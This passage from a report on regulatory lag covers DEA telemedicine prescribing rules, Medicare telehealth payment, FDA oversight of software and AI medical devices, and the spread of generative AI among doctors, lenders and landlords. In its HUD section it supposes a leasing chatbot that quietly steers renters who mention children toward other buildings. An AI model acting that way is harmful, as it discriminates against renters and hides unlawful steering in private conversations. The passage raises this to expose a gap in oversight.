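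One of the Act's seven exceptions for telemedicine covers doctors with a special DEA registration, which the DEA had to create by regulation. The DEA put other parts of the Act into an interim rule in April 2009 but left out the special registration. In the SUPPORT Act of 24 October 2018, a law on the opioid crisis, Congress gave the DEA one year to issue the regulation. The DEA had not proposed one by the deadline.

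When the pandemic began, the DEA used another of the seven exceptions, the one for public health emergencies. In two letters in March 2020, it let doctors prescribe controlled drugs in Schedules II to V by video without a prior examination. The schedules rank drugs from most to least restricted. Schedule II includes oxycodone and the stimulant Adderall, and Schedule V includes pregabalin. Doctors could also prescribe buprenorphine, a Schedule III treatment for opioid addiction, after a telephone call.

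That exception depended on the emergency, which was due to end in May 2023. On 1 March 2023 the DEA proposed two permanent rules, which would have let doctors prescribe some drugs, but not those in Schedule II, for 30 days before an in-person examination. Neither created the special registration. The public sent 38,369 comments in a month, and the DEA instead extended the pandemic rules four times.

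| Extension published | New expiry date | Days left when published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 May 2023 | 11 November 2023 | 1 |
| 10 October 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 32 |
| 19 November 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 42 |
| 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 0 |

These extensions kept care going but gave clinics little time to plan. In the fourth extension, the DEA cited unpublished data on 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions from 258 organizations in 2024. Doctors had written about 16% of them, more than 7 million, without a prior in-person evaluation.

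On 17 January 2025, the DEA proposed the special registration and issued narrower final rules on buprenorphine and on Department of Veterans Affairs patients. It received 6,475 comments on the proposal and published the final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December 2026, 18 years after the Act and seven years after the deadline. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, the minimum 30 days after publication.

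There are two kinds of special registration:

- The basic one covers Schedules III to V, so Ruth's neurologist could use it for pregabalin.
- The advanced one adds Schedule II and is for specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors.

A doctor also needs a separate DEA registration for each state where she treats such patients, unless she is exempt. Before prescribing, she has to check the databases of controlled-drug prescriptions in her own state, the patient's state, states that share data with either, and any state where she has reason to think the patient could fill the prescription. The DEA had proposed a check of every state's database but concluded from the comments that this was impracticable. It also dropped, for now, a plan to register the online platforms that connect patients with doctors.

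The change will be gradual. A temporary authority to prescribe lasts until 15 August 2027, and doctors who apply by then can keep prescribing by video while they wait for registration. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and doctors in 2032.

Medical groups mostly welcomed the rule. *ATA Action Applauds Landmark DEA Final Rule* (Cardillo, 2026) reports the telehealth industry's favorable response, and the AMA's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* praises the greater certainty for patients and physicians. But telehealth lobbyists thought some provisions could reduce access to drugs, according to *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026). The extra work falls heavily on psychiatry because clinicians who prescribe stimulants and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) by video are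 among those who need the registration, as Kuntz (2026) reports in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*.

The DEA has not explained why it took so long to create the registration. The law's default ban on remote prescribing was probably an important factor. As long as the DEA did nothing, the ban stayed in place, and the burden fell on patients who could not easily travel. After March 2020, the temporary rules removed much of the remaining pressure to act.

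### Why the guidance lag is negative

Telehealth regulators look very prompt by the measure used for the other cases. In 2020, 48% of people in traditional Medicare who received a service available by telehealth had at least one by telehealth, according to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026). HCFA issued its first instructions in January 1999, so the guidance lag for payment is about −21 years.

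This figure is misleading because the regulators partly controlled when telehealth became widespread. Telehealth could hardly reach a quarter of Medicare patients while Medicare paid only for video calls from rural clinics. The longer a ban holds adoption down, the more negative the lag becomes, so the strictest regulators seem to issue guidance fastest.

The wait for permission, which the 2013 notes on regulatory speed called regulatory delay, is more informative here. It can be measured from the first law or payment rule on the subject to the day doctors could ordinarily do what that law or rule restricted. For Medicare payment, the wait was about 21 years, from January 1999 to March 2020. For controlled drugs, the wait from the Ryan Haight Act was about 11 years to the temporary permission of March 2020 and 18 years to the permanent rule.

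Regulators were responsible for only part of these waits. Early video equipment was expensive and home internet connections were slow, so few patients would have used telehealth from home in 1999 even if Medicare had paid. The FAIR Health figures also suggest that demand was low in 2019 where Medicare's rules didn't apply. But by 2018 CMS itself reported that the technology had advanced considerably and that patients and doctors had become much more accepting of it. For at least the last few years before the pandemic, restrictive rules were the main cause of the delay.

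### What studies found after the waivers

In a 2024 Health Affairs article, Carter Nakamoto and colleagues grouped traditional Medicare patients by how much telehealth their health system used. They then compared changes in quality and cost between 2019 and 2021–22 in the top and bottom quarters of systems. Relative to patients at the low-use systems, those at the high-use systems had 2.2% more outpatient visits and 2.7% fewer emergency visits for reasons other than COVID-19. They also took their diabetes and cholesterol drugs more regularly. Spending rose by an extra $248 per patient a year, or 1.6%. Hospital stays and preventive care did not clearly differ.

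The comparison is fairly good because it removes lasting differences between health systems, but systems that embraced telehealth may also have changed in other ways. The effects were small in both directions. Telehealth apparently didn't make care much worse, and it didn't save Medicare money.

On fraud, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed billing by about 742,000 providers during the first year of the pandemic. The office used seven warning signs, such as billing for telehealth on an implausible number of days, and identified 1,714 providers whose billing posed a high risk. Medicare had paid them $127.7 million for telehealth. They were about 0.2% of the providers, but the office set its thresholds to catch extreme cases, so the review would miss more moderate overbilling. It did not establish that any of the 1,714 had committed fraud.

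Some companies abused the prescribing waivers. In June 2024 the Justice Department charged the founder and the clinical president of Done, an online company that treated attention deficit disorder, with illegally distributing Adderall. Prosecutors said the company had arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills. A jury convicted both in November 2025.

The evidence on overdoses is mostly about treatment for opioid addiction. In a 2022 JAMA Psychiatry article, Christopher Jones and colleagues compared 105,240 Medicare patients who began care for opioid addiction before the pandemic with 70,538 who began during it. The share who received addiction care by telehealth rose from 0.6% to 19.6%. In the pandemic group, patients who received telehealth care for addiction had 33% lower odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment, after adjusting for other characteristics. They were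 also more likely to stay on their medication.

Patients who choose telehealth may have more stable lives than those who don't, so the 33% is probably higher than telehealth's own effect. Another concern was that patients would misuse or sell buprenorphine prescribed by telephone. Lauren Tanz and colleagues checked death records from 46 states and the District of Columbia between July 2019 and June 2021. Buprenorphine was involved in 2.6% of opioid overdose deaths, and its share did not rise after the waivers.

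These results are reassuring about buprenorphine, which is a treatment for addiction. They provide little evidence about stimulants, sedatives or opioid painkillers, which carry a different risk of misuse.

### Whether to make the waivers permanent

The case for permanence rests on access and on the damage each lapse does. Kyle Zebley, who heads the American Telemedicine Association, told Medical Economics (2026) that about one in four Medicare beneficiaries uses telehealth in a given year. The official share was 23% in 2025, or 6.4 million people, down from 34% in 2021. Many of them live where Medicare used to refuse payment. According to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*, use is now higher among urban beneficiaries than among rural ones, for whom Congress wrote the original rules.

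Opponents can point to the extra spending and to the difficulty of checking whether a short video call took place or was necessary. The strength of these objections depends on the kind of care. HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports a study by Terrence Liu and colleagues, which used a national survey from 2021 to 2023 and found that patients had over 45% of their mental health visits by telehealth, but only 3.3% of other visits. Congress made mental health telehealth visits from home a permanent Medicare benefit in December 2020, but CMS does not support doing the same for other conditions.

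A compromise like this would protect most patients who rely heavily on telehealth. It would leave out people like Ruth, who have a physical illness and trouble traveling. The evidence on quality gives little reason to exclude them, although Congress might still decide that the benefit isn't worth the cost.

The argument over prescribing controlled drugs remotely is now about what conditions to attach. The DEA expects its rule to keep drugs from being diverted to illegal use without cutting off patients, especially those who are elderly, rural or unable to travel easily (DEA, 2026). The outcome is hard to predict, because the database checks and state registrations could deter careless prescribers but may also discourage careful ones who treat only a few remote patients. Doctors don't have to report their prescriptions until 2032, so from 2028 until then the DEA will have to rely mostly on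 pharmacy data.

The waivers at least produced evidence. For two decades, Congress and its budget office had argued about the cost of telehealth with very little data, because the restrictions prevented the use that would have generated it. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which early control also delays learning about the technology.

### Case dates

The lags below use Medicare's 2020 figure for all three questions because no comparable survey covers practice across state lines or controlled drugs.

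| | Payment (Medicare) | Licensing (state boards) | Prescribing controlled drugs (DEA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First commercial use | No exact date; Medicare paid from 1 January 1999 | No exact date | No exact date; online pharmacies by 2001 |
| Mass adoption | 2020 (48% of eligible patients) | 2020 (stand-in: Medicare figure) | 2020 (stand-in: Medicare figure) |
| First guidance | January 1999 | April 2014 (model policy); a 1996 model law covered practice across state lines | April 2001 (notice on internet prescribing) |
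| First binding rule | Late 1998, for payment from January 1999 | State licensing laws, older than telehealth | April 2009 (interim rule); special registration, 2 December 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Location limits waived since 17 March 2020, except during lapses | 2014 policy replaced in 2022 | None; temporary authority ends 15 August 2027 |
| Guidance lag | About −21 years | About −6 years | About −19 years |
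| Wait for permission | About 21 years, and still temporary | Not applicable: doctors could apply for a license in each state | About 11 years to temporary permission, 18 to a permanent rule |
| Time in force | Over 18 years for the location limits of 2001 | About 8 years for the 2014 policy | Nearly 7 years so far for the pandemic rules |
| Oversight gap | None | None | None |

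## Medical devices: software and machine learning

The FDA sees new technology earlier than most regulators, because companies generally can't sell a moderate- or high-risk medical device until the agency has reviewed it. It authorized its first AI devices in 1995. But it didn't publish final guidance that addressed AI-enabled devices by name until December 2024, after it had authorized more than 1,000 of them.

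Early review doesn't lead to early guidance, because FDA staff review products one at a time. A company learns from its reviewers what its own product needs, while its competitors see only a public summary. Staff also see only the products that companies submit, and a company that thinks its software isn't a medical device has no reason to submit it. For decades the industry was unsure which software counted as a device.

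### The routes to market

Software can be a medical device on its own or as part of a machine. The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what review a device needs before sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The counts of AI devices below come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

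| Route | Used for | What the company must show | AI devices by September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate risk (Class II) | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | The new type of device is safe and effective enough for a lower-risk class | 40 |
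| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | 21 |

About 96% of AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, in which the company compares its device with an older one on intended use, technology and test results. The company usually doesn't need a new clinical trial.

### The software policy that stayed a draft

On 25 September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy telling developers which software it regulated and which it might exempt. A 1989 redraft, described in FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996), would have exempted most stand-alone software if it involved "competent human intervention" before it could affect anyone's health. For example, the exemption would have covered a program that suggested a drug dose for a doctor to check, but not one that changed the dose by itself.

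By 1996 the FDA had found two problems with the redraft. Some companies were selling accessories to regulated devices without applying, probably because they thought the draft exempted them. Software had also become so complex that it was hard to tell when a doctor understood it well enough to notice a serious error.

The FDA never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that medical software had grown exponentially and become more varied and complex since 1989. The FDA's January 2005 list of guidance showed the draft as both current and withdrawn, and the agency published a correction the next month (FDA's *Annual Comprehensive List of Guidance Documents at the Food and Drug Administration*, 2005).

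For more than 15 years, FDA staff worked from a document that was officially only a proposal. Developers could at least read it, but after 2005 they were "somewhat in the dark" about when software was a device, according to BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*. The FDA also had 1991 guidance for its reviewers on computer-controlled devices, but it covered applications the agency had already received and was little help to a company deciding whether to apply.

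### Phone apps

The first app stores for smartphones opened in 2008. The FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2011) announced draft guidance on medical apps on 21 July 2011, two months after Pew found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone. The FDA issued the final version on 25 September 2013, two years and two months after the draft.

The FDA divided apps into three groups:

- Many apps are not medical devices, and the FDA doesn't regulate them.
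- Some meet the definition of a device but pose little risk, so the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. It calls this "enforcement discretion".
- A small subset could endanger patients if they went wrong, and the FDA regulates these as it would any other device.

In *Mobile Medical Applications* (2013), the FDA wrote that most apps then on the market fell into the first two groups. The test depends on what the software does, not on the machine it runs on, but the machine can add risks. A doctor who reads an X-ray on a phone has a smaller screen with less contrast, and may be in bright light. The FTC had a similar problem with disclosures that people could see on a desktop computer but not on a phone.

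The FDA still sorts apps this way. It has revised the guidance three times, in 2015, 2019 and 2022, mostly to match other guidance and a change in the law. The guidance depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. That test has held up better than the one in the 1989 redraft, which exempted software if a person could catch its mistakes, because that became harder to judge as software improved.

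The FDA had already issued one binding rule in this area, its final rule of 15 February 2011 on medical device data systems (Arnold & Porter, 2011). These products store, transfer or display data from medical devices without analyzing it.

### Software that advises doctors

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses alerts, guidelines or recommendations about a patient. The FDA announced a plan to write guidance on it in 2011, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Guidance on Decision Support Software*, but had not published a draft when Congress stepped in. The 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative software, wellness software unrelated to disease, and electronic patient records. It also removed decision support software that meets four criteria:

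- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The last criterion is close to the "competent human intervention" test that the FDA had found hard to apply 20 years earlier. Congress had put the criterion into law, so the FDA had to work out what it meant.

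FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017) announced the first draft on 8 December 2017, five days short of a year after the Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) announced a second draft on 27 September 2019. The final guidance came out on 28 September 2022, four years and nearly ten months after the first draft and about 11 years after the original plan.

The extra time did not produce agreement. The FDA said it had based the final 2022 guidance on comments about the 2019 draft. But in February 2023 the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to rescind the guidance, arguing that it differed materially from the draft, according to the National Law Review. Developers particularly disliked that the guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's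 risk of a specific disease.

The FDA relaxed both positions on 6 January 2026. It now uses enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, and it gives several risk scores as examples that it will leave alone. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare three versions of one such score:

| Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event | FDA's position since January 2026 |
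| --- | --- |
| Uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test to estimate future risk | No enforcement |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Review before sale |
| Adds genetic data with no established relevance | FDA oversight |

Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who specialize in FDA matters, welcomed much of the revision but warned that risk scores could endanger patients if companies did not validate them properly. They also thought it unusual that the FDA had made such large changes without asking for comments.

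In this case, skipping consultation saved years. The FDA's regulation on guidance practices provides for public input, which is probably part of why it is slower than agencies such as the OCC. But a version nobody has commented on is easier for the next commissioner to replace, and the 2022 text lasted three years and three months.

### Machine-learning devices on the FDA's list

The Cures Act left most medical machine learning under FDA regulation because the technology is mainly used to analyze images. Of the 1,614 AI devices that Mesko counted on the FDA's list in September 2026, 1,230 (76%) were radiology devices.

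| Year of authorization | AI devices |
| --- | --- |
| 1995–2009 | 16 |
| 2010–2014 | 21 |
| 2015–2019 | 196 |
| 2020–2024 | 867 |
| 2025 | 335 |
| 2026, to the September update | 181 |

These figures add up to 1,616, two more than the list's total, and the count in the last row will rise as the FDA publishes more summaries. None of the devices uses generative AI, for which the FDA had only reached the discussion paper stage in August 2026 (FDA, 2026).

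For 26 years the FDA published no count of AI devices. Its approval documents did not mark devices as AI, so Mesko's institute went through them and built its own database, which the FDA later cited as a source. Citeline's *New FDA Web Page Spotlights AI/ML Progress* reports that the FDA's first list, published in September 2021, had 343 entries. This was a long observational lag in Liu's terms, even though the FDA was the one agency with every application on file.

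The list still misses devices whose makers don't describe them in AI-related terms, because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for such terms, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Some of the growth since 2018 may come from companies using the word "AI" more readily, but the rise from 27 authorizations in 2017 to 335 in 2025 is too large for that to be the main explanation.

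### From discussion paper to guidance

The FDA reviews one version of a device and expects it to stay much the same. A company that makes a significant change must usually apply again. This suits a hip implant, but developers can improve a machine-learning model every few months by training it on new data.

On 2 April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that companies describe future changes to a device in their original application, so that the agency could approve them in advance. This was the FDA's first policy document on AI devices, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019). The agency acknowledged that it might need new legal powers to do this fully, and Congress granted them at the end of 2022. The FDA published draft guidance on 3 April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024, according to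 its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

The FDA took five years and eight months to go from discussion paper to final guidance, and spent about two-thirds of that time waiting for Congress. Once it had clear authority, it moved fairly fast, publishing the draft about three months later and finalizing it 20 months after that.

### How a pre-agreed change plan works

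The FDA calls such a plan a "predetermined change control plan". Its three parts are the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

A hypothetical company trained a model to flag signs of bleeding in brain scans, using scans from four hospitals that all have the same make of scanner. The model finds 94% of bleeds there but only 82% at hospitals with other scanners, so the company wants to retrain it on scans from those hospitals.

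1. The company describes the change: it will retrain the model up to twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The model will still look only for bleeding, and only in adults.
2. It sets out its method. Specialists will label the new scans, and the company will keep a separate set of test scans that the model never sees in training. A new version must find at least 90% of bleeds at the original hospitals and at the new ones, and raise false alarms on at most 8% of healthy scans.
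3. It assesses the impact. Retraining should help patients at the new hospitals but could make the model worse at the original ones, which is why each group has its own limit.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorizes both.
5. The company retrains the model, tests it, and releases the new version if it passes. It tells users about the change in the way the plan requires.

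| Version | Bleeds found, original hospitals | Bleeds found, new hospitals | False alarms | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorized model | 94% | 82% | 6% | On sale |
| First retraining | 95% | 91% | 7% | Company can release it |
| Second retraining | 89% | 98% | 6% | Company can't release it under the plan |

If the two groups of hospitals have equal numbers of bleeds, the second retraining finds slightly more of them overall than the first (93.5% against 93%). It still fails because its detection rate at the original hospitals has dropped below 90%. Without a separate limit for each group, the company could have released a version that was worse for patients at the original hospitals.

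The company doesn't need a new application for versions that pass, because the FDA treats changes made under an authorized plan as already reviewed (Healthcare IT News, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). Adding tumor detection to the model would fall outside this plan, so the company would have to apply again.

Change plans reduce paperwork for companies and let patients get better models sooner. But the FDA no longer checks each version before release, and it relies on the company to apply its own tests honestly. The plans cover only changes a company makes on purpose. If a hospital buys new scanners and the model gets worse, the plan doesn't ensure that the FDA finds out.

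The FDA issued a new version of the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to Knobbe Martens, eight and a half months after the first.

### The life-cycle draft

The change-plan guidance covers one part of an application. A broader draft, on what companies should submit for an AI device and how they should manage it over its life, took longer. The FDA had made it an "A-list" priority for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2024 but did not publish it until 7 January 2025, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

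The FDA then lowered the priority of the final version, putting it on the fiscal 2026 B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is back among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. As of early December 2026 the guidance was still a draft, nearly 23 months old. If the FDA uses the whole fiscal year, the final version will come about two years and nine months after the draft.

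| Guidance | First draft | Final | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General software policy | 25 September 1987 | Never; withdrawn in 2005 | Over 17 years as a draft |
| Phone apps | 21 July 2011 | 25 September 2013 | 2 years 2 months |
| Clinical decision support | 8 December 2017 | 28 September 2022 | 4 years 9 months |
| Clinical decision support, revised | None | 6 January 2026 | None |
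| Change plans for AI devices | 3 April 2023 | 4 December 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| AI device life cycle | 7 January 2025 | Not yet | At least 1 year 10 months |

The two quickest consultations were on guidance that made things easier for companies by exempting most apps or sparing developers new applications. Apart from the abandoned policy, the slowest was on which products the FDA could regulate. This pattern is plausible because companies fight harder over whether they need permission than over how to apply for it, but it is based on only a few cases.

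### What authorized devices disclosed

FDA review before sale is a stronger check than anything HUD or the FTC does, but it often leaves little public evidence. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes research in JAMA Network Open on 903 AI devices, about 77% of them in radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 (55.9%) at the time of clearance. A hospital deciding whether to buy one of the other 398 could not look up how well it had worked on patients.

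Companies may still have tested those 398 devices. The FDA's public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so the study measured what was disclosed, not what FDA reviewers saw. But a hospital has to rely on the public information when deciding whether to use a device, and a device that did well in one company's tests may do worse on different patients or scanners.

The FDA also has no settled way to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure their performance in real use. Congress later ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some stakeholders want such powers, while others think existing law is flexible enough. The FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology devices from the 510(k) process, which would remove the early view of the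 technology that sets the agency apart from other regulators.

### Case dates

No dated survey shows how many hospitals use machine-learning devices, so this section dates their widespread use to 2018, when yearly authorizations more than doubled, from 27 to 65. Authorization only allows companies to sell a device, and hospitals probably adopted the devices later, which would make the true guidance lag shorter than six years. The smartphone figure used for apps has the same bias, since many people who owned a smartphone in 2011 had no medical app on it.

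| | Medical phone apps | Machine-learning devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First commercial use | 2008 (first app stores) | 1995 (first FDA authorizations) |
| Mass adoption | May 2011 (stand-in: 35% of adults own a smartphone) | 2018 (stand-in: jump in authorizations) |
| First guidance | 25 September 2013; draft 21 July 2011 | 4 December 2024; draft 3 April 2023 |
| First binding rule | None on apps; a related rule on data systems, 15 February 2011 | None on AI in general |
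| Withdrawal | None; revised in 2015, 2019 and 2022 | First version replaced 18 August 2025 |
| Guidance lag | About 28 months; 2 months to the draft | About 6 years; over 4 years to the draft |
| Time in force | Over 13 years so far, as revised | Eight and a half months for the first version; over 15 months so far for the second |
| Oversight gap | About 28 months, with a draft available for most of it | About 6 years, during which the FDA reviewed devices one by one |

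## Generative AI: what regulators have issued since 2022

Of the four agencies in charge of trade practices, consumer finance, medical products and housing, only the FTC had told businesses how its law applies to generative AI in particular by early December 2026. Its staff did so in blog posts within four months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. None of the AI devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI, but American doctors use it, mostly to summarize research and write notes, and they rarely need the FDA's permission for that. Lenders and landlords didn't need permission to use it either.

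### How fast generative AI spread

The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in February 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). Among adults under 30, 61% use it, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports higher figures of 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, when the series began, and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It counts use of any generative AI, at work or at home, and excludes people over 64. Pew's question about chatbots in general gives results in between, at about a third of adults in 2024 and half in February 2026 (Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

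February 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's release, is a reasonable date for mass adoption among adults. By then 23% had used ChatGPT, which is close to a quarter and excludes people who had used only rival chatbots. Household internet access took just over four years from the first banner ads to reach the same level.

Use at work followed closely. In 2023, 21% of employees used AI at least occasionally in their jobs, according to a Gallup poll reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup asks about all AI, while Bick and colleagues asked about generative AI alone. In their first survey, in the third quarter of 2024, 33% of employed adults used it for work, so the share must have reached a quarter before then.

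Businesses appear to have adopted AI much more slowly. The Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. It stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest figure is 25.0% of establishments, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, so American businesses are only now reaching mass adoption.

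The share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it, mostly because a large employer counts as one firm but many workers. If a hospital with 155 employees uses AI and nine shops with five employees each do not, 10% of these employers use AI, but they employ over three-quarters of the workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found this pattern nationally. About 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while a survey of executives suggested that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that did. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. These figures reveal little about how heavily firms use AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

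### Doctors, lenders and landlords

The share of physicians who use AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in early 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offers. These totals cover all kinds of AI, but the most common tasks are ones that generative AI does.

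| Task | Physicians using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 21% | 28% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

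In 2024, fewer than a quarter of physicians used AI for any single task, but 21% used it to document visits and 20% to write care plans. Unless these were nearly all the same people, more than a quarter did at least one of the two, so mass adoption among physicians probably dates from 2024.

The best figures for lenders come from *What's Going On in Banking 2026* (Shevlin, 2026), a survey report by the consulting firm Cornerstone Advisors. It found that 49% of banks and 59% of credit unions had deployed generative AI by about the end of 2025. Shevlin warns that the 416 executives who answered came disproportionately from institutions that are forward-thinking about technology, so the true shares are probably lower. Allen found that about 30% of financial firms used AI of some kind by then.

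Mortgage lenders were further behind. Fannie Mae surveyed senior mortgage executives in 2018 and 2023 (Ghavami, 2023). The share that had fully deployed AI or machine learning fell from 14% to 7%, while limited or trial use rose from 13% to 22% (National Mortgage News, *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use*). The survey was too early to show much about generative AI. The end of 2025 is the safest date for lenders as a group.

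The share of property managers using AI tools rose from 21% in late 2023 to 45% in mid-2025, according to a study by IREM (2025), a professional institute, and AppFolio, which sells software to property managers. If the rise was steady, the share passed 25% in early 2024, but the first survey to show it above that level dates from mid-2025. Small landlords who manage their own buildings may be well behind these professionals.

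### The executive order of October 2023 and its deadlines

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects ranging from weapons risks to immigration and set dozens of deadlines for federal agencies. HUD had 180 days to publish guidance on tenant screening and housing ads, and did so on time. The order could only encourage the CFPB to do the same, because Congress had given that agency more independence from the president. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had to write a strategic plan for AI, which it published on 10 January 2025.

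President Trump revoked the order ten days later, on his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. On 23 January he ordered agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy of removing barriers to AI. The revoked order's deadline had led HUD to issue guidance unusually quickly, but it had also tied that guidance to the previous president's policy.

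HUD's two documents covered ad targeting and applicant-scoring software, which mostly use older kinds of AI. HUD seems to have published nothing about landlords' use of chatbots or text generators, either before or since its withdrawals of September 2025. If a property manager asks a chatbot to write a listing and it describes the apartment as ideal for a couple without children, the manager would be responsible for the text, and the Fair Housing Act bans adverts that state such a preference. The harder case is a leasing chatbot that keeps suggesting a different building once a renter mentions her children. That could be illegal steering, but each conversation is private, and HUD has not advised landlords how to test for it.

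### Bank chatbots and the CFPB

The CFPB published a report on chatbots in consumer finance in June 2023, when most bank chatbots still followed fixed scripts. It estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that the ten largest banks all had one. The report warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognize that a customer was disputing a charge. It also described customers stuck in "doom loops", unable to reach a person.

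The report came early and mentioned the new language models, but it was research with no legal force, and the CFPB never followed it with guidance for banks on generative AI. Its two circulars on explaining credit refusals would have covered a lender that used a language model to assess applicants, because they applied to any complex algorithm. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, before half of the banks in Cornerstone's survey said they had deployed generative AI.

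The bank supervisors left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, but two companies that buy mortgages from lenders have set requirements for AI. Fannie Mae's Lender Letter LL-2026-04, which took effect on 6 August 2026, sets out how lenders and loan servicers must govern AI and machine learning, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026). Freddie Mac had already made similar changes to its guide. These are contract terms, so they bind only lenders that sell to the two companies. But many lenders do, and one that ignores the terms risks losing its main buyer, which is arguably a stronger incentive than a supervisor's bulletin.

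### The FDA's committee meetings

The FDA created an advisory committee on digital health and devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative AI. The agency asked the committee's outside experts what a company should have to show before selling a device that uses generative AI, and how to monitor the device afterwards. Generative AI fits badly into the FDA's usual review. A model that flags bleeding in brain scans gives one of two answers, so the company can count its mistakes. A chatbot can give a differently worded answer each time, on subjects nobody tested, and its developer may change the underlying model without telling the device company.

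The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, and how the required evidence should change if people could buy it without a prescription or if it was for children. Many people were already talking to general chatbots about their problems, but their makers don't market them as treatments, so the FDA has no application to review.

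The discussion paper followed in August 2026, 21 months after the first meeting. This delay matters less than it seems, because the Cures Act put most of what physicians do with generative AI outside the FDA's authority or near its limits. The 17% of physicians who use AI to help with diagnosis are doing something closer to what the FDA regulates, but some of them are using older, authorized devices.

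### The FTC's blog posts and lawsuits

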